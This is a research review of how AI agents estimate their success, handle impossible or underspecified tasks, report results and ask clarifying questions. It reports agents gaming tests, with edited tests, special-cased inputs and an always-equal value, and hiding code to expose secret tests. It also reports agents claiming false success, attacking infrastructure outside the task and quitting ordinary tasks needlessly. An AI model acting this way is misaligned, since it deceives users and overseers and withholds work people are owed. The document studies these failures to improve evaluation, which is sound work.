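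Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software repair tasks, with a limit of 70 tool calls per task, and asked them after every call to estimate their chance of success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they later completed, so at first their estimates became better at distinguishing those tasks from the ones they later failed. But their confidence also rose slowly on the tasks they failed, and by the late steps their estimates were worse at distinguishing the two than at the start. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

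*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on 100 harder tasks, whose correct solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. A second agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, estimated the chance of success both during the work, when it saw the steps so far, and afterward, when it saw the finished code.

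| Model | Actual success | Estimate at 25% of the steps | At 50% | At 75% | After the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell as the work went on, by about the same amount on successful and failed runs. This brought the estimates closer to the true rate but did little to distinguish runs that would succeed from runs that would fail. At the 75% point, discrimination was 52% for Claude and 53% for GPT. Stopping the half of Claude's runs with the lowest estimates at that point would have ended roughly half of the successful runs and half of the failed ones. Gemini's discrimination rose from 49% to 64%, but it completed only about 22 tasks, so that figure is imprecise.

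Claude's confidence changed in opposite directions in the two studies. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent for its estimates, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent and prompted it to look for signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt. They also used different models and tasks. In both studies, Claude's late estimates did not reliably predict which runs would fail, so neither supports a rule that stops an agent when its stated confidence drops.

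Seeing the finished code didn't help much either. Discrimination was slightly higher before the work than after it for all three models (64% versus 55% for Claude, for example), but none of the differences was statistically significant. In one case, the agent beforehand estimated a 45% chance of successfully changing a web browser's dark mode, because it wasn't sure of the exact name of a setting. After seeing plausible code, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the code failed. All these models now have successors, which may show larger or smaller gaps.

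### Tasks that cannot be done

The most direct way to test whether an agent stops when it cannot complete a task is to give it tasks known to be impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks from two coding benchmarks by changing the automatic tests to contradict the written specification. In one task, an agent must write a function that counts certain numbers between 10 and 20. The correct count is 2, but the altered test passes only if the function returns 3. The "one-off" version of a task has a single wrong expected value, while the "conflicting" version has two tests that require different results for the same input.

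Agents had instructions to put the specification first, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. An agent could pass only by violating these instructions, so the ideal score was 0%. On 349 tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. On shorter programming problems, it passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions.

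Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected output, or counted the test's calls to a function and changed the answer on the second call. GPT-5 once created a value that compared as equal to any string, so that two contradictory comparisons would both succeed. Making the tests read-only prevents the edits but not the other tricks.

The setup put pressure on the agents to continue. After each failed submission, the software reported which tests had failed and let the agent try again, but the agent could not end the run early. Zhong and colleagues then let an agent that found an error in the task stop the run by submitting a phrase asking for human intervention. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated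 on 50% of the tasks without it.

An agent that doesn't cheat on an impossible task may stop, or it may keep trying honestly until its turns run out, so a 9% cheating rate doesn't mean that GPT-5 stopped in the other 91% of cases. A test should separately count the cases in which the agent cheated, stopped and gave the right reason, stopped and gave a wrong one, or used up its turns.

An evaluation should also report how many solvable tasks the agent no longer completes. Zhong and colleagues describe this loss as relatively small, but even a small loss can exceed the number of false solutions prevented when few tasks are impossible. If 50 of 1,000 tasks are impossible, cutting cheating by 45 percentage points would prevent about 22 false solutions, while needlessly stopping on 3% of the other 950 tasks would lose about 28 good ones.

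The wording of the instructions can matter as much as giving the agent a way to exit. On conflicting versions of the shorter problems, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under a looser prompt and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop if it found a flawed test. o3 still cheated in 33% of cases under the strictest prompt.

The tasks in *ImpossibleBench* are impossible because two documents contradict each other, which anyone can find by comparing them. The agent could often write the correct function, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent recognizes the limits of its ability. Agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. To test whether an agent recognizes its limits, a developer could use solvable tasks that the agent has failed in many earlier attempts. Guan and colleagues' number puzzles were tasks of this kind, and most models almost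 never declined them unless the prompt encouraged it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test. OpenAI gave models some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark, in which the agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. It also hid a second copy in nearby infrastructure that was easier to attack but not part of the assignment. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs.

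This is a large improvement in restraint. However, an agent that doesn't cheat may still not report that it failed. Astra's chain of thought also discussed the test unusually often here, mostly to consider whether the task was deliberately impossible. It might therefore behave differently on a hard task it takes to be real.

### An explicit option to quit

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) compared three prompts on 12 models. One did not mention quitting, one allowed the agent to quit at any time, and one required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. The 144 scenarios simulated tools such as bank accounts and door locks. Most of the danger came from vague instructions, so the test covers tasks that are unsafe to continue rather than tasks beyond the agent's ability.

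When only given permission to quit, the models did so between 0% and 34% of the time. The table shows the results for the strict instructions, with arrows marking the change from the prompt without a quit option to the strict one. Another language model rated safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

| Model | Quit rate | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
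| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

Across all 12 models, safety rose by an average of 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. That is plausible for Claude 4 Sonnet, whose helpfulness was low to begin with, but GPT-4o lost more helpfulness than the average. An agent that quit 72% of ordinary tasks would be useless, and this test can't show whether Claude would do so because every scenario was designed to be risky.

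A high quit rate is also not a goal in itself. GPT-5 quit about one-sixth as often as Claude 4 Sonnet, but it scored nearly the same on safety and was much more helpful. It often found a safe way to do the task, which is better than stopping. The quit rate is most informative when the tester knows which tasks the agent should have quit.

### How cheating distorts a capability measurement

Agents that cheat instead of admitting failure also make it harder to measure what they can do. METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, summarizes a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard harness. On one task, the model put hidden code in its intermediate submissions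 to reveal the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

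Suppose an agent attempts 20 long tasks, completes 6 honestly, cheats on 8 and fails 6. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (6 of 12) if the tester discards the 8 cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so a difference this large on long tasks changes it substantially.

None of the three ways to score an attempt in which the agent cheated is right. The agent might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Discarding it removes the most informative tasks, and METR was left with no data for several of its long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term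 trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

If the model had admitted that it couldn't do the task, each of these cases would have been a clear failure. METR thinks the prompts in its harness and the wording of the tasks can affect how often models cheat, so giving models an explicit way to report failure might have produced a more useful measurement. Testers can also close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks to see whether the model can solve them without cheating.

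### Honest reports at the end

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) found that early agents frequently failed by making up results. The simplest way to test for this is to remove something the task requires and check whether the agent mentions this in its final report. A tester might disable the search tool, delete a file the instructions refer to, or ask about a chart without attaching it. Because the tester knows what is missing, there is little doubt about whether the agent admitted it.

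The main measure should be the share of failed tasks that the agent reports as completed. If an agent fails 10 of 100 tasks and claims success on 5 of those, its false reports make up 5% of all tasks but 50% of its failures. A second agent that fails 50 tasks and claims success on 10 of those makes twice as many false reports, but it tells the user about 80% of its failures, compared with 50% for the first agent. In a good report, the agent also states which parts work and how it checked them. The test should include completed tasks too, to detect agents that avoid false claims by adding "this may not work" to every report.

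OpenAI introduced a set of deception tests with GPT-5 and later extended it. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it added a test of whether the model asks for unnecessary confirmation, so that an agent can't appear careful just by asking constantly. For GPT-6 Astra, it used coding tasks chosen to elicit false claims about completed actions, verification or background work still running. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims four times as often as Astra. When the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to say so ten times as often as Astra.

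These ratios show a clear improvement, but a user also needs the absolute rates, because a fourfold difference could mean 40% against 10% or 4% against 1%. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage it in its products, so the rates in normal use should be lower. A simulation based on 54,218 past coding tasks by OpenAI employees is closer to normal use. OpenAI's monitoring software flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.6% of Astra's runs and 19.5% of Sol's. False reports, such as overstated confidence and exaggerated success, account for only part of this category.

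Results also depend on what counts as deception. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the measured deception rate on an impossible coding task fell from 57% to 2.1% under a stricter definition. An agent might write "I've updated the function" without mentioning that three tests still fail. Every word is true, but the user will probably assume the job is finished. A tester should therefore count false statements and misleading omissions separately and publish examples of each.

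When nobody knows the true outcome, a second agent can review the work, but its estimates depend on its instructions. Kaddour and colleagues compared reviewers told to estimate whether the code was correct with reviewers told to look for bugs first. Of the 300 runs across the three models, 216 failed. The ordinary reviewers gave 72% of these failures at least a 70% chance of being correct, compared with 45% for the bug-hunting reviewers. A team that accepted every change rated 70% or higher would have let through roughly 155 faulty changes with ordinary review and 97 with bug-hunting. Bug-hunting cost about twice as much per review ($0.52 instead of $0.23). For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-hunting prompt lowered all the estimates by a similar amount and did not help the reviewer identify failures.

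Reviewers can also accept a bad excuse. Zhong and colleagues had Claude models read transcripts in which an agent had cheated, and the models missed 35% to 58% of the cases on the larger software tasks. In one missed case, the agent was supposed to stop a program from using an outdated setting, but the altered test required that setting. The agent kept it, citing "backward compatibility", and the reviewer accepted this.

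If models show less dishonesty, they may have become more honest or learned to hide it. METR warned that if future models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to avoid detection. This is a greater concern with Astra, because OpenAI found that its chain of thought reveals less about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. A test with a broken search tool helps because the tester knows the tool is broken and can check the agent's final report against that fact, without trusting the chain of thought. However, a model might still behave better because it recognizes the test. Developers can reduce that risk by also checking a random sample of real tasks that the agent has reported as complete.

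## Testing whether agents ask when instructions are incomplete

Some tasks are impossible for an agent only because the user left out information that the agent could get by asking. Suppose a user wants the number of "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database but hasn't said how short a quick stop is. The agent can write the query, but it has no basis for choosing between 20 seconds and 25. A test of asking has to show whether the agent notices the gap, asks about it and uses the reply.

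### Building a fair test

A fair test has four parts:

1. **A task the agent can do with complete instructions.** Otherwise, a failure may only reflect a lack of ability.
2. **A missing fact that the agent can't find or guess.** If a file in the project defines "quick", the agent should read the file instead of asking.
3. **Someone to ask.** This can be a person or a program, as long as it knows the missing fact.
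4. **A count of both errors.** The tester counts the gaps the agent never asked about and the questions that didn't concern any gap.

The agent attempts each task with complete instructions, with incomplete instructions and nobody to ask, and with incomplete instructions and someone to ask. Suppose it completes 80, 40 and 60 of 100 tasks respectively. Without the missing information, it completes 40 fewer tasks, and being able to ask recovers 20 of them. The tester should also offer someone to ask when the instructions are complete, because otherwise an agent that asks about everything would look careful.

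### How much an answer helps

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the three conditions to 500 real software issues, which are bug reports or change requests. GPT-4o shortened each issue and removed much of its detail. Another copy of GPT-4o played the user, with access to the original issue. It could answer only from that issue or reply that it didn't have the information.

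In this experiment, the prompt required the agents to ask, because they mostly didn't ask otherwise. The results therefore measure how much answers help an agent, not whether it would ask unprompted. Interaction improved success by up to 74% relative to working from the shortened issue alone. With interaction, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full issue, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59%, and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

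These percentages measure performance relative to an agent's full performance, and are easily mistaken for the share of lost tasks that asking recovered. In the earlier example, an agent that completes 60 tasks instead of 80 reaches 75% of its full performance, but asking recovered only half of the 40 tasks it had lost because of the gaps.

The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, information the original issue didn't necessarily include. An agent could have found those files by searching the code, so asking about them was partly a shortcut. Claude Sonnet 3.5 resolved 60% of the issues where it got this information and 38% of the others. Qwen 3 Coder resolved 52% with it and 55% without it, and often searched the code again after the user had told it where to look. Each agent chose when to ask, so the issues in the two groups may also have differed in difficulty.

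In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues checked whether agents could tell complete issues from shortened ones. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 89% of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was right 84% of the time. The other four models did much worse, and changing the prompt helped only a little. The shortened issues contained less code and fewer error messages than vague issues written by real users usually do, so real gaps may be harder to notice.

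### Choosing the one necessary question

An agent that knows something is missing still has to work out what to ask. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, isolated this step with reasoning problems that lack exactly one necessary fact. In one example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem asks how many she has left. With $x_0$ for the eggs she started with and $x_1$ for those she ate, the number left is

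$$y = x_0 - x_1, \qquad x_1 = 1$$

The known values and the equation don't determine $y$, so the problem is underspecified. Asking for $x_0$ would provide enough information to solve it, while asking for $x_1$ would be useless because its value is already given. This definition makes a question objectively right or wrong, which is rarely possible when a request depends on the user's taste.

The benchmark contains school maths problems in words and as equations, logic puzzles about the properties of a person called Alice, and planning problems about stacking blocks. In the planning problems, the model sees part of the starting arrangement and has to find the shortest way to a goal. The model picks its question from a list that includes "No questions needed", which is the correct choice for some of the planning problems because they are solvable as they stand.

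OpenAI's o1-preview chose a correct question for 98% of the maths equations and 91% of the word problems, but for only 50% of the logic puzzles and 42% of the planning problems. A simple search program that looked up to ten steps deep found one for 99.8% of the logic puzzles and 94% of the planning problems.

Being able to solve the complete problem did little to help Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking choose the right question. When Li and colleagues kept only the problems it could solve with the missing fact restored, its accuracy at choosing the question rose from 47% to 54% on planning problems and stayed at 37% on logic puzzles. The logic result is weaker evidence because those puzzles have true-or-false answers and the model needed to get only one completed version right, which it could often do by guessing.

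The models also rarely indicated that they lacked information. In a set of planning problems where 42% were missing a fact, the models could reply "not sure". Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did so in 1.4% of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 4.6% and GPT-4o in 0.7%. These models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The test is also easier than real work in one respect, because a model that can pick a good question from a list may not come up with it unaided.

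### Gaps that appear during the work

Many gaps aren't visible in the instructions. A programmer may learn only after opening the code that two parts of a request conflict. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built a test around such gaps. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, adapted 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks from existing benchmarks. Human experts added three to five gaps to each task, 1,131 in total:

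- Missing information makes up 42% of the gaps. The undefined "quick pit stops" are an example.
- Ambiguous requests make up 36%. A user asks for countries in the Middle East, for instance, and people draw that region's borders differently.
- Contradictions make up 22%. One request asks for statistics on northern California schools but names schools in southern California.

Each gap had to affect the result and have one definite answer that appeared nowhere in the agent's materials. The researchers rejected gaps that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as retrying three times. They also required that filling one gap not reveal the answer to another.

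To check that agents could find the gaps only by working on the tasks, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the database or its documentation. It found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore. A test that allowed questions only at the start would have missed most of the gaps this agent could find.

Agents asked questions through a tool backed by Llama 3.3 70B. If an agent asked about one of the recorded gaps, the tool returned the answer. Otherwise, it returned only "irrelevant question".

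### A score for missed gaps and wasted questions

Recall here is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that are relevant to a gap. Trinh and colleagues combine them in a score called Ask-F1:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions and finds four of them. Its recall is 80%, but only 4 of its 50 questions are relevant, so its precision is 8%. Its score is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average of precision and recall would be 44%, which would reward the agent for asking many irrelevant questions. If it had found the same four gaps with five questions, it would have scored 80%.

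Ask-F1 can favor an agent that asks few questions over one that finds most of the gaps. An agent that asks only one question, about one of the five gaps, has 100% precision and 20% recall, for a score of 33%. That is more than twice the score of the agent that found four gaps, although the second agent is much closer to a correct result. A user's preference between them would depend on how disruptive a question is and how serious a mistake would be, as in the contract example, but Ask-F1 applies the same trade-off to every task.

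### Results with full information and with a choice to ask

An agent passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The figures below come from the paper's main results table, which matches the fuller leaderboard at the end of the paper. The running text gives slightly different best results for agents that could ask (38% on databases and 12% on software).

| Tasks and model | Passed with full information | Passed when it could ask | Gaps found | Relevant questions | Ask-F1 |
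|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
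| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Trinh and colleagues attribute the fall in pass rates to poor judgment about when to ask. The gaps-found column supports this, but the pass rates exaggerate the problem because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four in about 13% of attempts. Some of the loss may also come from answers that arrive after the agent has built on a wrong assumption, as Gulati and colleagues found when they delayed missing information.

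The leaderboard includes two newer models. GPT-5.5 passed 32% of the software tasks and 27% of the database tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 15% and 39%. On the software tasks, GPT-5.4 had passed only 1%, and its recall was 27%, compared with 55% for GPT-5.5. Both companies have since released stronger models, so these scores don't show how well the best agents of late 2026 ask.

### How the GPT, Claude and Gemini models failed

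The GPT models asked too little. On database tasks with an average of four gaps, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one question per task, so it could hardly have found more than a quarter of the gaps. Most of the models' reasoning errors came from a false belief that they applied consistently, and being able to ask makes little difference to an agent that doesn't notice it is guessing. In one run, a model that had to find mentorship badges silently dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another, the model built its query on a column that, according to the documentation, didn't exist in the database.

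Claude Opus 4.6 detected more gaps but often failed to act on them. In some runs, it wrote in its reasoning that the task was infeasible and then submitted an answer it had identified as wrong. Among database failures in which Claude pursued the wrong goal or made something up, Trinh and colleagues found this in 9 of 20 runs when it had nobody to ask and 8 of 20 when it could ask. On software tasks, Claude asked 4.7 questions per task, more than any of the other three models, but only about a quarter were relevant.

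Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per task on the database tasks. Only 36% of them were relevant, but it found almost as many gaps as Claude did. Without the option to ask, Gemini often explored the database but never ran the decisive query. The researchers stress that with the option, queries with wrong details rose from 38% to 82% of its tool failures. That share rose because stalled runs fell from 28 to 3, while runs with a wrong query fell only from 19 to 14. The option didn't help Gemini in this way on software tasks.

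The researchers describe these patterns as stable properties of each model family, but GPT-5.5 found about half the gaps in both kinds of task, compared with about a quarter or less for earlier GPT models. Developers should therefore treat the patterns as descriptions of particular versions and repeat the test after each update. Another language model sorted the failures into types, and the researchers checked random samples of its work by hand.

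### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, to ask better questions. They used reinforcement learning with the following rewards:

- +0.3 for a question that targets a recorded gap
- −0.1 for an irrelevant question or one about a gap the agent has already resolved
- at the end, the share of the task's gaps that the agent found

Suppose a task has four gaps, and the agent finds three of them with five questions. It gets 0.9 for the three relevant questions, loses 0.2 for the other two, and gets 0.75 at the end, for a total of 1.45. The agent that asked 50 questions and found four of five gaps would score −2.6, less than the 0 it would get for asking nothing.

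The reward still allows many wasted questions. In a task with four gaps, each newly found gap is worth 0.55, including its share of the final reward. Asking a question therefore has a positive expected reward if the chance of finding a new gap is more than about 15%. For users who dislike interruptions, the developer could raise this threshold by increasing the penalty.

The researchers trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and tested each on 30 unseen tasks of both kinds. Each version's precision and recall improved on the kind of task it had trained on. Its pass rate did too, although training didn't reward completing the task. Each version also asked better questions on the other kind of task, but these gains were smaller.

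Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty that it couldn't resolve alone. The transfer does show that it learned more than facts about databases. But both kinds of task had three to five gaps each, the same tool for questions and the same judge. The model could have learned only that every task has several gaps and that specific questions get answers, and that would have transferred too. Testing the trained model on complete tasks would separate the two explanations, because an agent that detects gaps should ask almost nothing there. There were also only 30 test tasks of each kind, so one extra success changes the pass rate by more than 3 points.

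### Comparing models and harnesses

The harness can also affect whether an agent asks, since it determines what the model sees and how a run ends. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of five models and four harnesses on 48 tasks, such as setting file permissions or producing a sales report. Each task had one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the limits on what the agent may do were either ambiguous or missing. Each pairing of model and harness ran every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

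The agents got no reply when they asked a question. To estimate how much an answer would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete version. In the table, a run succeeds if the agent completes the task and respects the limits.

| Version of the task | Completed | Respected the limits | Succeeded | Asked | Estimated success with answers |
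|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous limits | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Missing limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

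Agents asked most often when the goal was missing, the most obvious gap, but still in fewer than a third of runs. They asked least often about missing limits. Unlike a missing goal, which tends to stop the work, a missing limit doesn't keep the agent from finishing, so nothing in the task prompts it to ask.

The wording of the task may have caused some of the violations in the last row. In the complete version of a scheduling task, the user bans access to a private profile and a packet of validation data. In the version with missing limits, the user omits the ban and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opened the packet still failed the test, though most people would say the user had invited it to. The 0% success rate is therefore weak evidence that agents overstep.

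The estimates in the last column are probably too favorable. They assume that the user supplies all the missing information and that the agent then works as well as if it had known it from the start. They also don't account for any limit the agent broke before it asked.

When instructions were incomplete, agents asked questions in an average of 26.6% of runs with the NullClaw harness, and in 8.5% to 10.7% with Codex, NanoBot and OpenClaw. The harness's effect depended on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of runs with NullClaw and 3% with OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked in about 10% with NullClaw and 19% with OpenClaw. A published rate of asking therefore means little unless the report names the harness. Agents using NullClaw also asked more often when the instructions were complete, by about 6 percentage points over the average for the other harnesses, so some of their extra questions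 were unnecessary.

Huang and colleagues ran Codex in its non-interactive mode, which is meant for work without a user present. An agent that infers nobody will reply has less reason to ask, so the figures may understate how often Codex asks in ordinary use.

Strong performance with complete instructions didn't carry over to incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate on complete tasks, at about 84%, but averaged 17% on the incomplete versions, behind DeepSeek V4 Flash at 25%. Because the agents' questions went unanswered, a run that stopped to ask usually counted as unfinished. A ranking based only on finished work can therefore favour an agent that guesses over one that rightly asks. Codex had a higher actual success rate than NullClaw, 22% to 20%, but NullClaw led 36% to 30% when the researchers also gave credit for questions.

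### What the simulated user accepts

In HiL-Bench, the program that answers questions can reject reasonable ones. The researchers compared it with human judgments and found a precision of 97% and a recall of 91%, so it rejected about 9% of the questions that people considered relevant. An agent needs an answer about every gap. If it asked one good question about each of four gaps, and the rejections were independent, it would get all four answers only about 69% of the time. It could rephrase a rejected question, but the reply "irrelevant question" gives it a reason to drop the subject.

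The rules are also strict about broad questions. Suppose the instructions omit only the time limit for a quick pit stop. If the agent asks how the report should treat unusual pit stops, the program may judge the question too vague. A colleague would probably mention the time limit or ask what the agent meant. Gemini's low precision on database tasks may partly reflect this strictness, since Trinh et al. describe many of its questions as broad.

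An agent that asks about several gaps in one question gets an answer about only one of them. This makes scoring simple, but it disadvantages an agent that combines its questions into one message to save the user's time. An agent trained on this benchmark could learn to interrupt the user four times when one message would be enough.

The simulated user in Vijayvargiya and colleagues' study has nearly the opposite weakness. It can answer freely from the full issue, so a general request for more detail might get an agent most of what it needs. Neither simulation accounts for real users forgetting things, misreading questions and taking hours to reply. The simplest check would be to show a sample of the agents' recorded questions to people who know the missing facts and count how many they would have answered.

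### When every task needs a question

Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if their reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking. This filter isolates whether an agent asks when it must, but it removes every task in which a sensible assumption would have worked. In ordinary work, many gaps in instructions have an obvious default or matter so little that the user would rather not be asked. The results therefore don't show how often an agent should ask.

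Precision doesn't fully solve this problem, because it counts wasted questions only in tasks with several gaps, where a specific question has a fair chance of addressing one. Needless questions, like needless declining, add up when few real tasks require asking. If an agent asked in 90% of tasks with a gap and 30% of those without, this benchmark would measure only the 90%. But if a tenth of real tasks had a gap, three-quarters of the tasks in which the agent asked would have needed no question.

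The other benchmarks handle this somewhat better. Li and colleagues include planning problems that need no question, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues mix complete and shortened issues in their detection test. AM-Bench has a complete version of every task, but some of its incomplete versions may not need a question either. One request tells the agent to "pick a suitable summary" of a file, and the agent succeeds only if it submits the number of lines. A user who writes that has left the choice to the agent, so a short description of the contents would be a reasonable reply, and a question might only annoy them.

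HiL-Bench already has tasks with complete instructions, but the agents attempted them without the tool for asking. Running these tasks again with the tool would take little extra work and would show how often each agent asks when it already has everything it needs. A third set of tasks, with gaps in the instructions that have a safe and common default, would show whether the agent can make a sensible choice and tell the user what it assumed.

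## Getting agents to ask better questions

An agent that guesses instead of asking is often doing what its training rewarded. Developers can correct this with anything from a sentence in a prompt to training on simulated conversations.

### Why training discourages questions

Developers commonly train models on the preferences of raters, who read a conversation and rank several possible next replies. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that this is why models seldom ask clarifying questions. A rater can see that a full answer looks useful but can't see what a question would lead to, because the conversation stops there. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work that supports this explanation, in which training on human preferences was associated with fewer follow-up questions.

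*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides complete code that also converts the text to lowercase and removes common words, which the user didn't request. The other reply asks what the user wants. An automatic judge that was given only these replies scored the code higher, although it was wrong for this user. When the reward also covered two or three simulated later turns, the question scored much higher.

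Rewards for completed tasks can have the same effect. Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at a task with two equally likely readings. It guesses in 12 attempts, half of them correctly, and asks in the other four. If nobody replies, those four attempts earn 0. Under GRPO, asking then has an advantage of −0.77, while guessing averages +0.26. If a simulated user replied and all four succeeded, asking would have an advantage of +0.77 and guessing would average −0.26. So completion rewards discourage questions mainly when nobody in the training environment can answer them.

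Rewarding only task completion can also favour harmful guesses. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested office agents with email, calendar and ticket tools. Of the 337 runs that failed its side-effect measure, 252 still met the user's goal, so they would have been rewarded as successes.

### Prompts and a tool for asking

The easiest remedy is to tell agents to ask, but it is unreliable. *Task Success Is Not Enough* instructed every model to ask a short question if the request was ambiguous. On ambiguous requests, 38.8% of runs still failed the side-effect measure, compared with an average of 8.4% for the benchmark's other traps.

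A prompt can also produce too many questions. When Wu and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to ask follow-up and clarifying questions, the share of its code that passed the tests rose from 9.3% to 11.0%, and its documents came slightly closer to what the simulated user wanted. But in a study with real people, one participant complained that the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over". Judging by the published times, participants spent about 6% longer with the prompted model than with the unprompted one.

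A dedicated question tool lets the harness pause the run until the user replies. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, includes one in which the agent stops to let the user choose a workflow. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) gives a robot two tools for contacting a person. The robot uses one to ask a question and wait for the answer, for example when two objects look alike, and the other to report something without waiting, such as the start of a long action. It should ask only after checking its map of the scene and its current view.

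An agent that has a tool for asking questions may still ask poor ones. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o with a plain question tool asked an average of 2.68 questions per ambiguous request, but only 43% of its tool calls were right. It asked 2.15 questions even when nothing was missing. Giving it information about what each tool requires raised the share of correct calls to 56%, with about as many questions. Developers should probably try this first, since it needs no training.

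### A separate check for gaps

An agent working on a task may overlook what it doesn't know, so some systems check the request for missing information in a separate step. *Ask or Assume?* assigns this check and the coding to different agents.

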